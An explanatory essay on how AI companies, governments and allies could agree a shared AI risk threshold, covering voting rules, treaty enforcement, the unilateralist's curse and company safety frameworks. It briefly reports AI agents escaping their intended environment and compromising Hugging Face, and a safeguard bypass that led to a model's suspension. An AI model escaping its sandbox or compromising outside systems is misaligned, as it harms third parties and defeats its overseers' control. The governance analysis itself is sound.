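# Negotiating a common AI risk threshold among organizations with different risk appetites

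## What a risk threshold is and why organizations set it differently

A risk threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a level of risk, meaning the probability and size of a harm, above which a system may not go ahead without further safeguards. AI companies, government agencies and allied militaries all set such thresholds, some in writing and some only in practice. They often have to share one because a government buys a company's model, rival companies sign the same pledge, or two armies run the same software. But they rarely accept the same amount of risk. The shared threshold can then follow what the least strict member accepts, what the strictest demands, or a system of tiers above a common floor.

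The US government and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over such a limit in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards that keep the model from helping with cyberattacks, and the government learned of their report. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), citing a person close to the company, reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

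Anthropic and the US government had apparently looked at the same finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the software flaws that the model had found as minor and said other public models could find them too. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people had. The government's letter gave no details. *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, made an argument that favors the government: Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so if Fable's safeguards are easy to bypass, the public has roughly the model that the company meant to withhold.

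Companies also differ from one another. That spring, the UK AI Security Institute tested two models on a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a company. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the two companies chose different release conditions, meaning rules on who can use a model and how. Anthropic gave its model to only about 40 organizations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and kept less guarded versions for vetted defenders, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported.

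### Appetite, tolerance and three kinds of threshold

Risk appetite is how much risk an organization is willing to take on in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept in a particular decision, such as releasing a model. OpenAI applied its tolerance in the fall of 2026 when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A company can make such a decision without disclosing its limit. Partners who want to share a limit need to know what it is, so they need a risk threshold, which is a limit written down in advance that specifies the probability and size of harm.

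Other industries have long had risk thresholds. US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collected these figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and found no clear equivalent at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Those companies had instead based their limits on what a model can do.

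A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model that triggers further safeguards. Developers use capability thresholds because ability is easier to test than risk. Compute thresholds are cruder still. They trigger legal duties when training uses a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act has a compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and that a former US executive order had one at 10²⁶. Computation is a poor guide to danger, but a developer can forecast it before training starts. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute thresholds as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They think risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions if anyone could estimate the risks reliably.

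Organizations do not always follow these definitions, so two of them can agree to adopt a "risk threshold" and mean different things by it. The US standards agency NIST has used "risk tolerances" for what Koessler and colleagues call "risk thresholds", some business standards use "risk appetite", and OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

### From a risk threshold to a test

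Koessler and colleagues describe three steps for converting a risk threshold into a capability threshold. An organization states its risk threshold, builds a risk model that traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, and then looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

In an example with invented figures, an organization sets its risk threshold so that releasing a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion in the next year by at most one percentage point. Its analysts expect 20 criminal groups to try such an attack with the model's help. They test the model on a simulated attack and call the share of runs it completes q. Because real targets are harder than simulated ones, they guess that a model that completes every run would give each group a 0.5% chance of success, and that this chance falls in proportion to q.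 The added risk is then roughly 20 × 0.005 × q, or 0.1q, which reaches one percentage point when q is 0.1. The capability threshold is therefore one completed run in ten, which testers can check directly, unlike the risk of a billion-dollar attack.

A model that crosses the threshold can still be released if safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model that completed every run would add about ten points of risk, but safeguards that stopped nine in ten of the criminal attempts would reduce that to about one. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains this threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

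The method is weak in every part of the formula except q. If 40 groups tried instead of 20, the capability threshold should fall to one run in twenty, even though the model hasn't changed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in current practice, capability thresholds often leave out the threat landscape and other outside conditions. Koessler and colleagues add that companies mostly ask whether an ability could cause disaster, and seldom how probable that is. Many thresholds are not linked to a tolerated level of risk at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance.

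### Why the numbers differ

Suppose another developer keeps the one-point limit but puts each group's chance of success at 0.1% instead of 0.5%. A defense ministry agrees with the 0.5% but badly wants the model for its own network defenders and will accept five points of added risk. Both capability thresholds come out at one run in two. The written policies are the same, but better data on real intrusions could lead the developer to change its threshold and would not affect the ministry's.

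Probability estimates can differ greatly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes arguments about AI on a popular podcast, also traces most of the dispute to causal models and forecasts rather than morals.

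Organizations that share a forecast may still weigh the outcomes differently. Dutch nuclear regulators require an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less probable. A regulator who counted only expected deaths would require it to be ten times less probable. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows accidents that kill 1,000 people a yearly probability of at most 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows at most 1 in a billion. Some of this gap may come from scope, since a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be tighter, but much of the 100,000-fold difference would remain unexplained. Thresholds also depend on the benefits an organization expects and the harm a false alarm would do. An organization that mostly fears blocking a useful model will set a looser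 limit than one that mostly fears missing a dangerous one.

Thresholds also differ because a developer collects the revenue from a release, while most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on other people. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators than companies define the thresholds. But governments have their own interests too. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House opposed giving Mythos to some 70 more companies in the spring of 2026 because of concerns about security and computing capacity. The concern about capacity seems to reflect the government's interest as a customer more than a judgment about danger.

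Outside pressure also affects where organizations set their thresholds, so a partner's risk appetite may change during a negotiation. Companies respond to competitors, investors and possible legal liability, and elected governments respond to voters. In August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI tightened its practices, while Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as something of a role reversal. Weeks later, Anthropic updated its models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

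### What evidence can settle

Evidence can narrow a disagreement about probability, but it helps little when members value outcomes differently, bear different losses or answer to different people. In those cases they have to bargain, compensate one another or accept separate rules. The defense ministry in the example might agree to the stricter threshold if its own defenders got early access in return.

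The Fable dispute ended after 18 days through a mix of evidence, concessions and separate rules. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the joint review, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. This evidence bore directly on whether Fable 5 had added any danger. Anthropic also made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, even though it regarded the behavior as routine defensive work and the filter gives programmers more false alarms. It promised government evaluators early access to new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. A set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 while foreign partners waited, which amounts to a separate rule for each group.

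Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these counted most. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), wording that fits a bargain at least as well as a finding of fact. The parties also did not settle on a threshold, and Anthropic conceded afterwards that governments still had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass.

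Discussion may not resolve even disputes about probability. *Why They Disagree* discusses an earlier project in which experts spent months in structured debate and converged very little. The Fable question was probably easier to settle because it was small and testable (can other models do this too?), whereas no experiment available now will settle a forecast for 2100. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk, so a company's forecast may reflect its commercial interest. They suggest using outside assessors and splitting a scenario into steps so that each assessor estimates only one.

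### Whether to have a common threshold at all

The best argument for a common threshold is that the harm from one member's system falls on the others. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no say in how much risk OpenAI took. Small risks also add up. Ten developers who each stay just under a one-point limit may together add nearly ten points, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that without a shared baseline the total can climb unnoticed.

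Strict members also fall behind lax ones. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, acknowledges that a fixed standard could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's reason in June 2026 for not pausing alone was that the "least cautious" would catch up. Companies can resist this pressure, though. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks on its own, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

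Partners also need to be able to predict one another. The law firm Steptoe used the Fable order to make this point about companies that had built their work around a single model and could lose it overnight. The same would apply, with higher stakes, to a military operation if one ally's limits suddenly ruled out a tool the others depend on.

However, a common threshold reduces its members' autonomy. The Frontier Model Forum itself treats the trade-off between risk and benefit as a matter of public values, and those values differ between countries. A country with few doctors may reasonably accept more risk for a capable medical model than a country with many. A single limit overrides that judgment for every member that would have chosen a different one.

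The number may also be wrong, and a joint agreement is harder to correct than a company policy. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the attackers. Forecasts in this field also become outdated quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold stays useful longer than a list of required safeguards because developers can find new ways to meet it. They also advise that such thresholds should, for now, inform decisions rather than determine them. This is sensible advice for one company but awkward for a group, because a limit that only informs decisions will not restrain the lax member the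 others were worried about.

Smaller developers have another reason to distrust a common threshold. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic and its outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and the company doubled the staff working on them. A common threshold that assumed this much effort would shut out developers who cannot afford it, regardless of how dangerous their models are. Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026) reported similar concerns about monopoly over a White House accord that Google, Meta and OpenAI back, though a weekly roundup is weak evidence. Lighter requirements for small developers would help, but these developers can also build dangerous models.

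## Three rules for combining different tolerances

Organizations that want a common threshold have to turn several risk tolerances into one limit. Under the least-strict-member rule, also called the lowest common denominator, the threshold is whatever the most risk-tolerant member will accept. Under the strictest-member rule, the threshold is whatever the most risk-averse member demands. A tiered approach sets different duties for different systems, uses or members, usually on top of minimum protections that every member must meet and may exceed.

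Members usually choose a decision procedure rather than one of these rules by name, and the rule tends to follow from the procedure. Suppose five allies may each use any AI system they like until all five agree on a restriction. The least strict ally can then reject every limit tighter than its own. Now suppose that no ally may connect a system to their shared network until all five approve it. The strictest ally can then keep out every system that exceeds its own limit. Both procedures require unanimity, but if the allies fail to agree, the first allows deployment and the second prevents it.

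Majority voting with exemptions, as in much EU lawmaking, tends to produce tiers. A majority can pass a limit that the laxest member dislikes, and it often exempts some uses or members to keep members from leaving. Tiers can also arise without a vote, as when NATO countries attach national caveats, which restrict what their own forces may do in a joint operation.

Unanimity is very common between countries. In a database of international environmental agreements cited in Hovi and Sprinz's *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases and the actual practice in 79%. Maggi and Morelli (2003) suggest this is because nobody can force a sovereign country to obey a vote, so an outvoted country may ignore the result. In their model, this makes unanimity the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Companies that sign a voluntary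 pledge are in a similar position.

### Four organizations and one combined risk

Suppose four organizations accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. Suppose also that each operates at its limit and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − (0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.31%. The table shows how this figure changes under different rules.

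| Arrangement | Members' limits | Combined yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 500; 1 in 100 | 1.31% |
| All relax to the laxest limit | 1 in 100 for all four | 3.94% |
| All adopt the strictest limit | 1 in 10,000 for all four | 0.04% |
| Strictest limit, but the laxest member leaves | 1 in 10,000 for three; 1 in 100 for the leaver | 1.03% |
| Floor of 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 500; 1 in 500 | 0.51% |

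A lax common limit does no harm if the members treat it as a minimum standard. The three stricter organizations then keep their own limits, and the combined chance stays at 1.31%. If they treat it as permission to loosen their limits, the combined chance triples. Competition encourages them to do so, and some companies have marginal-risk clauses that let them weaken safeguards when rivals lack those safeguards.

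The strict rule gives by far the lowest risk, but only while the laxest member stays. If that member leaves and keeps its old limit, the combined chance rises to 1.03%. That is only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than with no agreement, even though the other three members have tightened their limits by as much as twentyfold.

Exit does more damage if the leaver gains market share. Suppose customers move to it because it releases products sooner, and its risk grows with its business. If its business grows by about 28%, the combined chance returns to 1.31%, and if it doubles, the chance is 2.03%. The remaining members may not keep to the threshold for long either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind pushed players toward unsafe choices.

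The floor of 1 in 500 requires only the laxest member to change, and that member must cut its risk fivefold instead of a hundredfold. Whether this is better than the strict rule depends on how likely that member is to leave. If it would certainly accept the floor, the floor gives the lower expected risk when the member is more than about 47% likely to leave the strict agreement. If it would double in size after leaving, a chance above about 24% is enough.

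These figures assume that the floor limits risk itself. Many agreements would instead require safeguards or safety spending, and members can comply while taking more risk elsewhere. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI labs respond to more productive safety work by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain. If members cancelled 30% of the floor's risk reduction in this way, the combined chance would be 0.75% instead of 0.51%. The figures also assume that members' failures are independent. If a single shared flaw would cause every failure, the risk without an agreement would be close to 1% and would depend almost entirely on the laxest member's limit.

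### When members misjudge a system

In the example above, each organization knew its own risk. Now suppose five members have to judge whether a system is dangerous, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous one. If any member may deploy it alone, the chance that a dangerous system is released is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Under majority vote it is 0.86%, because at least three members have to make the mistake. Under unanimity it is 0.001%.

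The error rates reverse for a safe system that each member has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting. Unanimity blocks it 41% of the time, and majority vote blocks it 0.86% of the time. If any member may deploy alone, the system stays unused 0.001% of the time.

The best voting rule therefore depends on how much worse members think one mistake is than the other. With these error rates, and if dangerous and safe systems are equally common, a simple majority is best when releasing a dangerous system is up to nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring four votes out of five to release a system is best between nine and 729 times, and unanimity is best only above that. Members with different risk appetites will disagree about this ratio, so they may also disagree about which voting rule to use.

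Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the tendency toward too much action the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N agents each estimate the true value V of an initiative with a random error, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the error, the chance that at least one agent undertakes a harmful initiative is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent goes ahead about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does is about half. This happens even though the agents are neither selfish nor biased, because the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead.

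The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an initiative, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council or treaties that every signatory must ratify. Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies without committing to any. One is a majority vote among those able to act, which resists outliers because it in effect follows the median estimate. They note, however, that majority voting has known problems and that another procedure might be better. Agents who cannot communicate could each demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where true values vary as much as the errors do, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

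Voting helps much less when members' errors are not independent. Suppose half of each member's 10% error comes from a safety test that all five use. Unanimity then releases a dangerous system about 5% of the time instead of 0.001%, and majority vote does so only slightly more often. Five members who rely on the same evaluator have little more protection than one, so paying for a second evaluator might help more than adding another vote.

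The model also assumes that everyone has the same aims. If the most risk-tolerant member understands the risk and accepts it, outvoting that member only settles whose preference counts, because there is no mistake to correct.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede a historical objection, that many advances came from people who defied majority opinion. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a more useful answer, that the seriousness of the curse depends on what happens after the decision. A chemist can safely put forward a doubtful drug because years of trials follow. The curse is serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong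 thought future AI would involve all three. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so no later trial can catch the mistake.

### When the least strict member has the last word

The best-known argument for expecting the least-strict-member rule is political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program" (1980). It assumes that decisions need everyone's consent, that states act rationally, and that each cares only about its own payoff. If the parties also judge a measure purely on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ..." (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz). For the four organizations, the law predicts a threshold of 1 in 100.

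Underdal later added that only pivotal parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. For example, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it. In an AI agreement, a small company with ordinary models would not be pivotal, but a company with one of the few leading models probably would be.

Hovi and Sprinz argue that the law holds in fewer cases than scholars often assume. It applies best when the parties have no agreement yet and would each act alone if talks failed. Once they have adopted a limit that stays in force until they agree to change it, the member that most favors the limit can keep it in place. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked economic sanctions, but once the sanctions were in place, any permanent member could block their removal.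 Similarly, the laxest member would keep its veto over an AI threshold that lapses every year, while the strictest would gain a veto if the threshold continued until the members repealed it.

The order of votes can also matter. Suppose two allies would each accept a limit of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 rather than have none. If they vote on the strict limit first, the laxer ally can veto it, knowing that its partner will then accept the loose one. Likewise, the stricter ally can veto the loose limit if that vote comes first. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore decide the outcome, unless one ally can credibly threaten to walk away.

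European environmental law also provides a counterexample. In the late 1980s, countries that opposed strict rules on catalytic converters for small cars held up an agreement while decisions required unanimity. The EU then switched to majority voting and adopted an ambitious standard. Underdal's law is therefore a reasonable forecast for a new voluntary pledge, but a poor one for an institution that already has limits and can outvote its members.

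### Keeping members in the agreement

Outvoting a member is of little use if that member can leave. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Barrett points out that countries may decline to join a treaty or withdraw from one, and that no third party can force them to join or stay. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. Barrett considers participation more important than compliance because the worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, and a threat strong enough to prevent that will also prevent smaller violations.

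Such threats are hard to make credible because punishment usually hurts the members who carry it out. If three AI companies stop sharing security research with a fourth, they also lose the fourth company's research. After a defection, the others may prefer to renegotiate, and the defector knows this. Barrett finds that with three or more parties, it may be impossible to design a self-enforcing treaty that achieves full cooperation. Cooperation is also often hardest when it would do the most good, because large gains require heavy penalties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had already concluded from two models that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

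The members may then have to choose between a "narrow but deep" agreement and a "broad but shallow" one. In the four-organization example, the broad agreement is better, since having all four under the floor leaves a risk of 0.51%, while having three members at 1 in 10,000 and the fourth outside leaves 1.03%. But Barrett notes that free riding can persist even when every country has signed, because the parties may have secured full membership by asking for too little. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an AI pledge has reduced risk.

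Recent work on AI companies gives somewhat more reason for hope. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and if it is high, only restraint can. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

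High risk helps cooperation in this model because the disaster ruins the firms themselves. In Barrett's problems, much of the harm falls on others, as it would with most AI-assisted cyberattacks. The risk may also have to be very high to encourage cooperation. With the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who both stay safe earn 59 each, and one who switches to unsafe development earns 121.6 if no disaster follows. Switching becomes worse than staying safe only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 51.5%. The payoffs are invented, but a risk of 1 in 100 is so far below this that self-interest alone would probably not restrain the laxest organization.

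Negotiators can also reduce the reward for leaving an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race. By this standard, a slightly weaker limit might be better if inspectors can detect a violation within days.

### Whether extra caution is wasted

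In the four-organization example, a strict member's caution reduces the group's risk even if the others remain lax, because each organization adds its own separate risk. Caution by one member may not reduce the risk of misuse, however. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if one developer releases a model without restrictions, criminals can use it instead of equally capable models with restricted access. The laxest member then determines the whole group's risk of misuse.

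The economist Jack Hirshleifer named such cases weakest-link public goods in 1983. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (Brooks) describes his example of a low island where each resident builds part of the sea wall. The lowest section determines everyone's protection, so nobody gains by leaving the work to the neighbors. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer found the least free riding when the smallest contribution determined the result and the most when the largest did (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

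This is encouraging when members want the same level of protection, but less so when their risk appetites differ. If one islander wants a high wall and the other a low one, the cautious islander will build only to the lower height, since anything above it is wasted. A careful AI company might likewise see no point in keeping expensive misuse filters once a rival has released an equally capable model without them.

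Brooks objects that the cautious islander could wall off just their own half. On a square island, this takes three side-lengths of wall, compared with two for half of a joint wall around the whole island. If the neighbor walls off the other half, they can share the dividing wall, so the two build five lengths in total instead of four. Separate protection therefore takes more wall but does not depend on the neighbor. For AI, a defense ministry can keep an ally's system off its own servers, and a bank can strengthen its own network. Where such protection works, a strict member can tolerate a lax one. It is less clear what a single country could wall off if a rival's model helped someone start a pandemic.

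Strict members may also lead others to tighten their standards. Vogel and Kagan's *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* restates the argument of Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* that economic integration, under certain circumstances, strengthens consumer and environmental standards instead of weakening them. Scholars call this the California effect, after the state's rules on car emissions. Manufacturers who want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its standard, and then have less reason to oppose the same standard at home. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found that developing countries' exports of cars and parts to stricter countries went together with stricter emission standards at home. This is a correlation, and countries that already planned to tighten their rules may also have sought stricter export markets.

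For AI, the effect depends on whether a developer sells the same version everywhere. The Fable 5 order covered only foreign nationals, yet every user lost the model. A developer with better identity checks could follow the strict rule only where it applies. The effect is also weak for models used only inside a company, because they don't need market access.

### Ways past the least ambitious result

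Underdal recognized that reluctant parties sometimes accept a limit they would otherwise reject in return for compensation, known as a side payment. EU members used side payments in the 1980s while negotiating emission limits for large power plants under unanimity. According to Hovi and Sprinz, they compensated countries that had sided with the United Kingdom, the least ambitious member, until the UK stood alone and conceded.

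*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes deals in which AI labs share intellectual property and the gains from joint work. Suppose the lab that finishes first pays an investment cost I, its system works safely with probability π, and the runner-up receives a share S of the value. Finishing first is then better than finishing second only if the value exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). If I is $1 billion and π is 0.8, the value must exceed about $1.6 billion when the runner-up gets 10%, and $6.25 billion when it gets 40%. As the share approaches half, the labs have hardly any reason to race. They would still need to verify that their partners keep to the deal, which is easier when few labs are involved.

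Payments are also hard to enforce. Barrett argues that the payments in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poor ones. A member that expects compensation also has a reason to exaggerate its risk appetite.

Issue linkage ties an agreement on one question to benefits or penalties on another. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The threat was credible because members feared that production would otherwise move to those countries. Members also threatened to restrict trade with Russia, itself a member, when it was about to break the rules. An AI agreement could tie compliance with its threshold to chips, cloud computing or early access to models. *International Agreements on AI Safety*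 (2025) reviews proposals for a joint research program that would attract countries to a treaty. Linkage would work best on members that depend on the others, so it might work less well on a leading developer with its own chips and data centers.

A conditional commitment is a promise to adopt a stricter limit if others do the same. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating what it will do at each level of effort by the others. A calculation then finds the most ambitious combination that satisfies every condition, which becomes binding. In the four-organization example, the laxest member might offer 1 in 500 if all the others are at 1 in 1,000 or stricter. The member now at 1 in 500 might offer 1 in 1,000 if nobody is laxer than 1 in 500. Neither would move alone,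 but each offer meets the other's condition, so both move and the combined chance falls from 1.31% to 0.41%.

The evidence for this mechanism is still mostly theoretical. In a simple simulation by Heitzig and colleagues, it produced better results than no negotiation, but worse than the theory predicts. Results from a fuller climate model were inconclusive. Heitzig and colleagues also assumed that everyone keeps their promises. Members that are already strict have less left to offer, so their past restraint gives them little bargaining power.

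The wording of the condition matters too. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) finds that in weakest-link games the best pledge is to match the lowest investment among the other players. Nobody who makes this pledge risks being the only one to spend money on safety. But it commits careful members to lower their standards to match a lax one, which would leave the four organizations at 3.94%. A pledge to match improvements while keeping one's current limit avoids this.

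Entry-into-force conditions apply the same idea to a whole agreement, which binds no one until enough members have joined. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) analyzes a similar arrangement in which players get their contributions back if the group falls short. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) simulates commitments that take effect only above a minimum number of participants. It finds that rewarding those who keep the commitment can produce high cooperation whatever the minimum.

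Requiring everyone to join gives each member a veto. If five members each have a 10% chance of refusing, an agreement that needs all five fails 41% of the time, and one that needs only four fails about 8% of the time. But the missing member may be the one whose participation would reduce risk the most. Without the laxest organization, even the strictest agreement in the example leaves a risk of 1.03%. Negotiators could require that member's signature, but it could then demand a looser limit or a larger payment.

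## How AI companies' thresholds differ and depend on one another

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the UK and South Korea. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider risks intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

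The words "by it" let each signer set its own tolerance. One company could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe and another 1 in 10,000, and both would keep the promise. In the four-organization example, this corresponds to the "no agreement" row, except that the members write down their limits. Publishing the limits still helps, because outsiders can compare them and notice when a company loosens one.

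By December 2025, four more companies had signed the Seoul pledge, and twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks. These policies set out which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The AI evaluation group METR compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All of them described safeguards for released models. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. Amazon, Cohere and Naver set no conditions for halting development, although the pledge they signed in Seoul covers it.

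METR recorded whether a policy had each element, which is a poor measure of how strict the policy is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the same month, graded the same twelve companies in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria that SaferAI researchers drew from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

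A young industry will naturally score badly against nuclear power, and the researchers graded the companies' documents rather than their conduct. The more useful figure is probably 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve. The median company could triple its score by copying those practices from its peers.

Companies have a reason to keep their thresholds vague. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a small sum for these companies, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

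### Different dangers and different baselines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they define it differently. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold, which METR quotes from version 3.0 of the company's framework, if its help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

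When a company measures new models against a fixed baseline, a rival's release doesn't make its threshold harder to reach. Suppose a rival's downloadable model already teaches novices most of what they need. A new model with the same knowledge adds little to what is available today, but it still crosses OpenAI's threshold because it is far more helpful than the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is also unaffected by newer models, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its upper biology threshold.

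The upper biology thresholds differ more. Anthropic's threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it by being able to replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. OpenAI's "Critical" level also covers a model that can carry out the full production of an already regulated pathogen without human help. Such a model might cross OpenAI's upper threshold but not Anthropic's.

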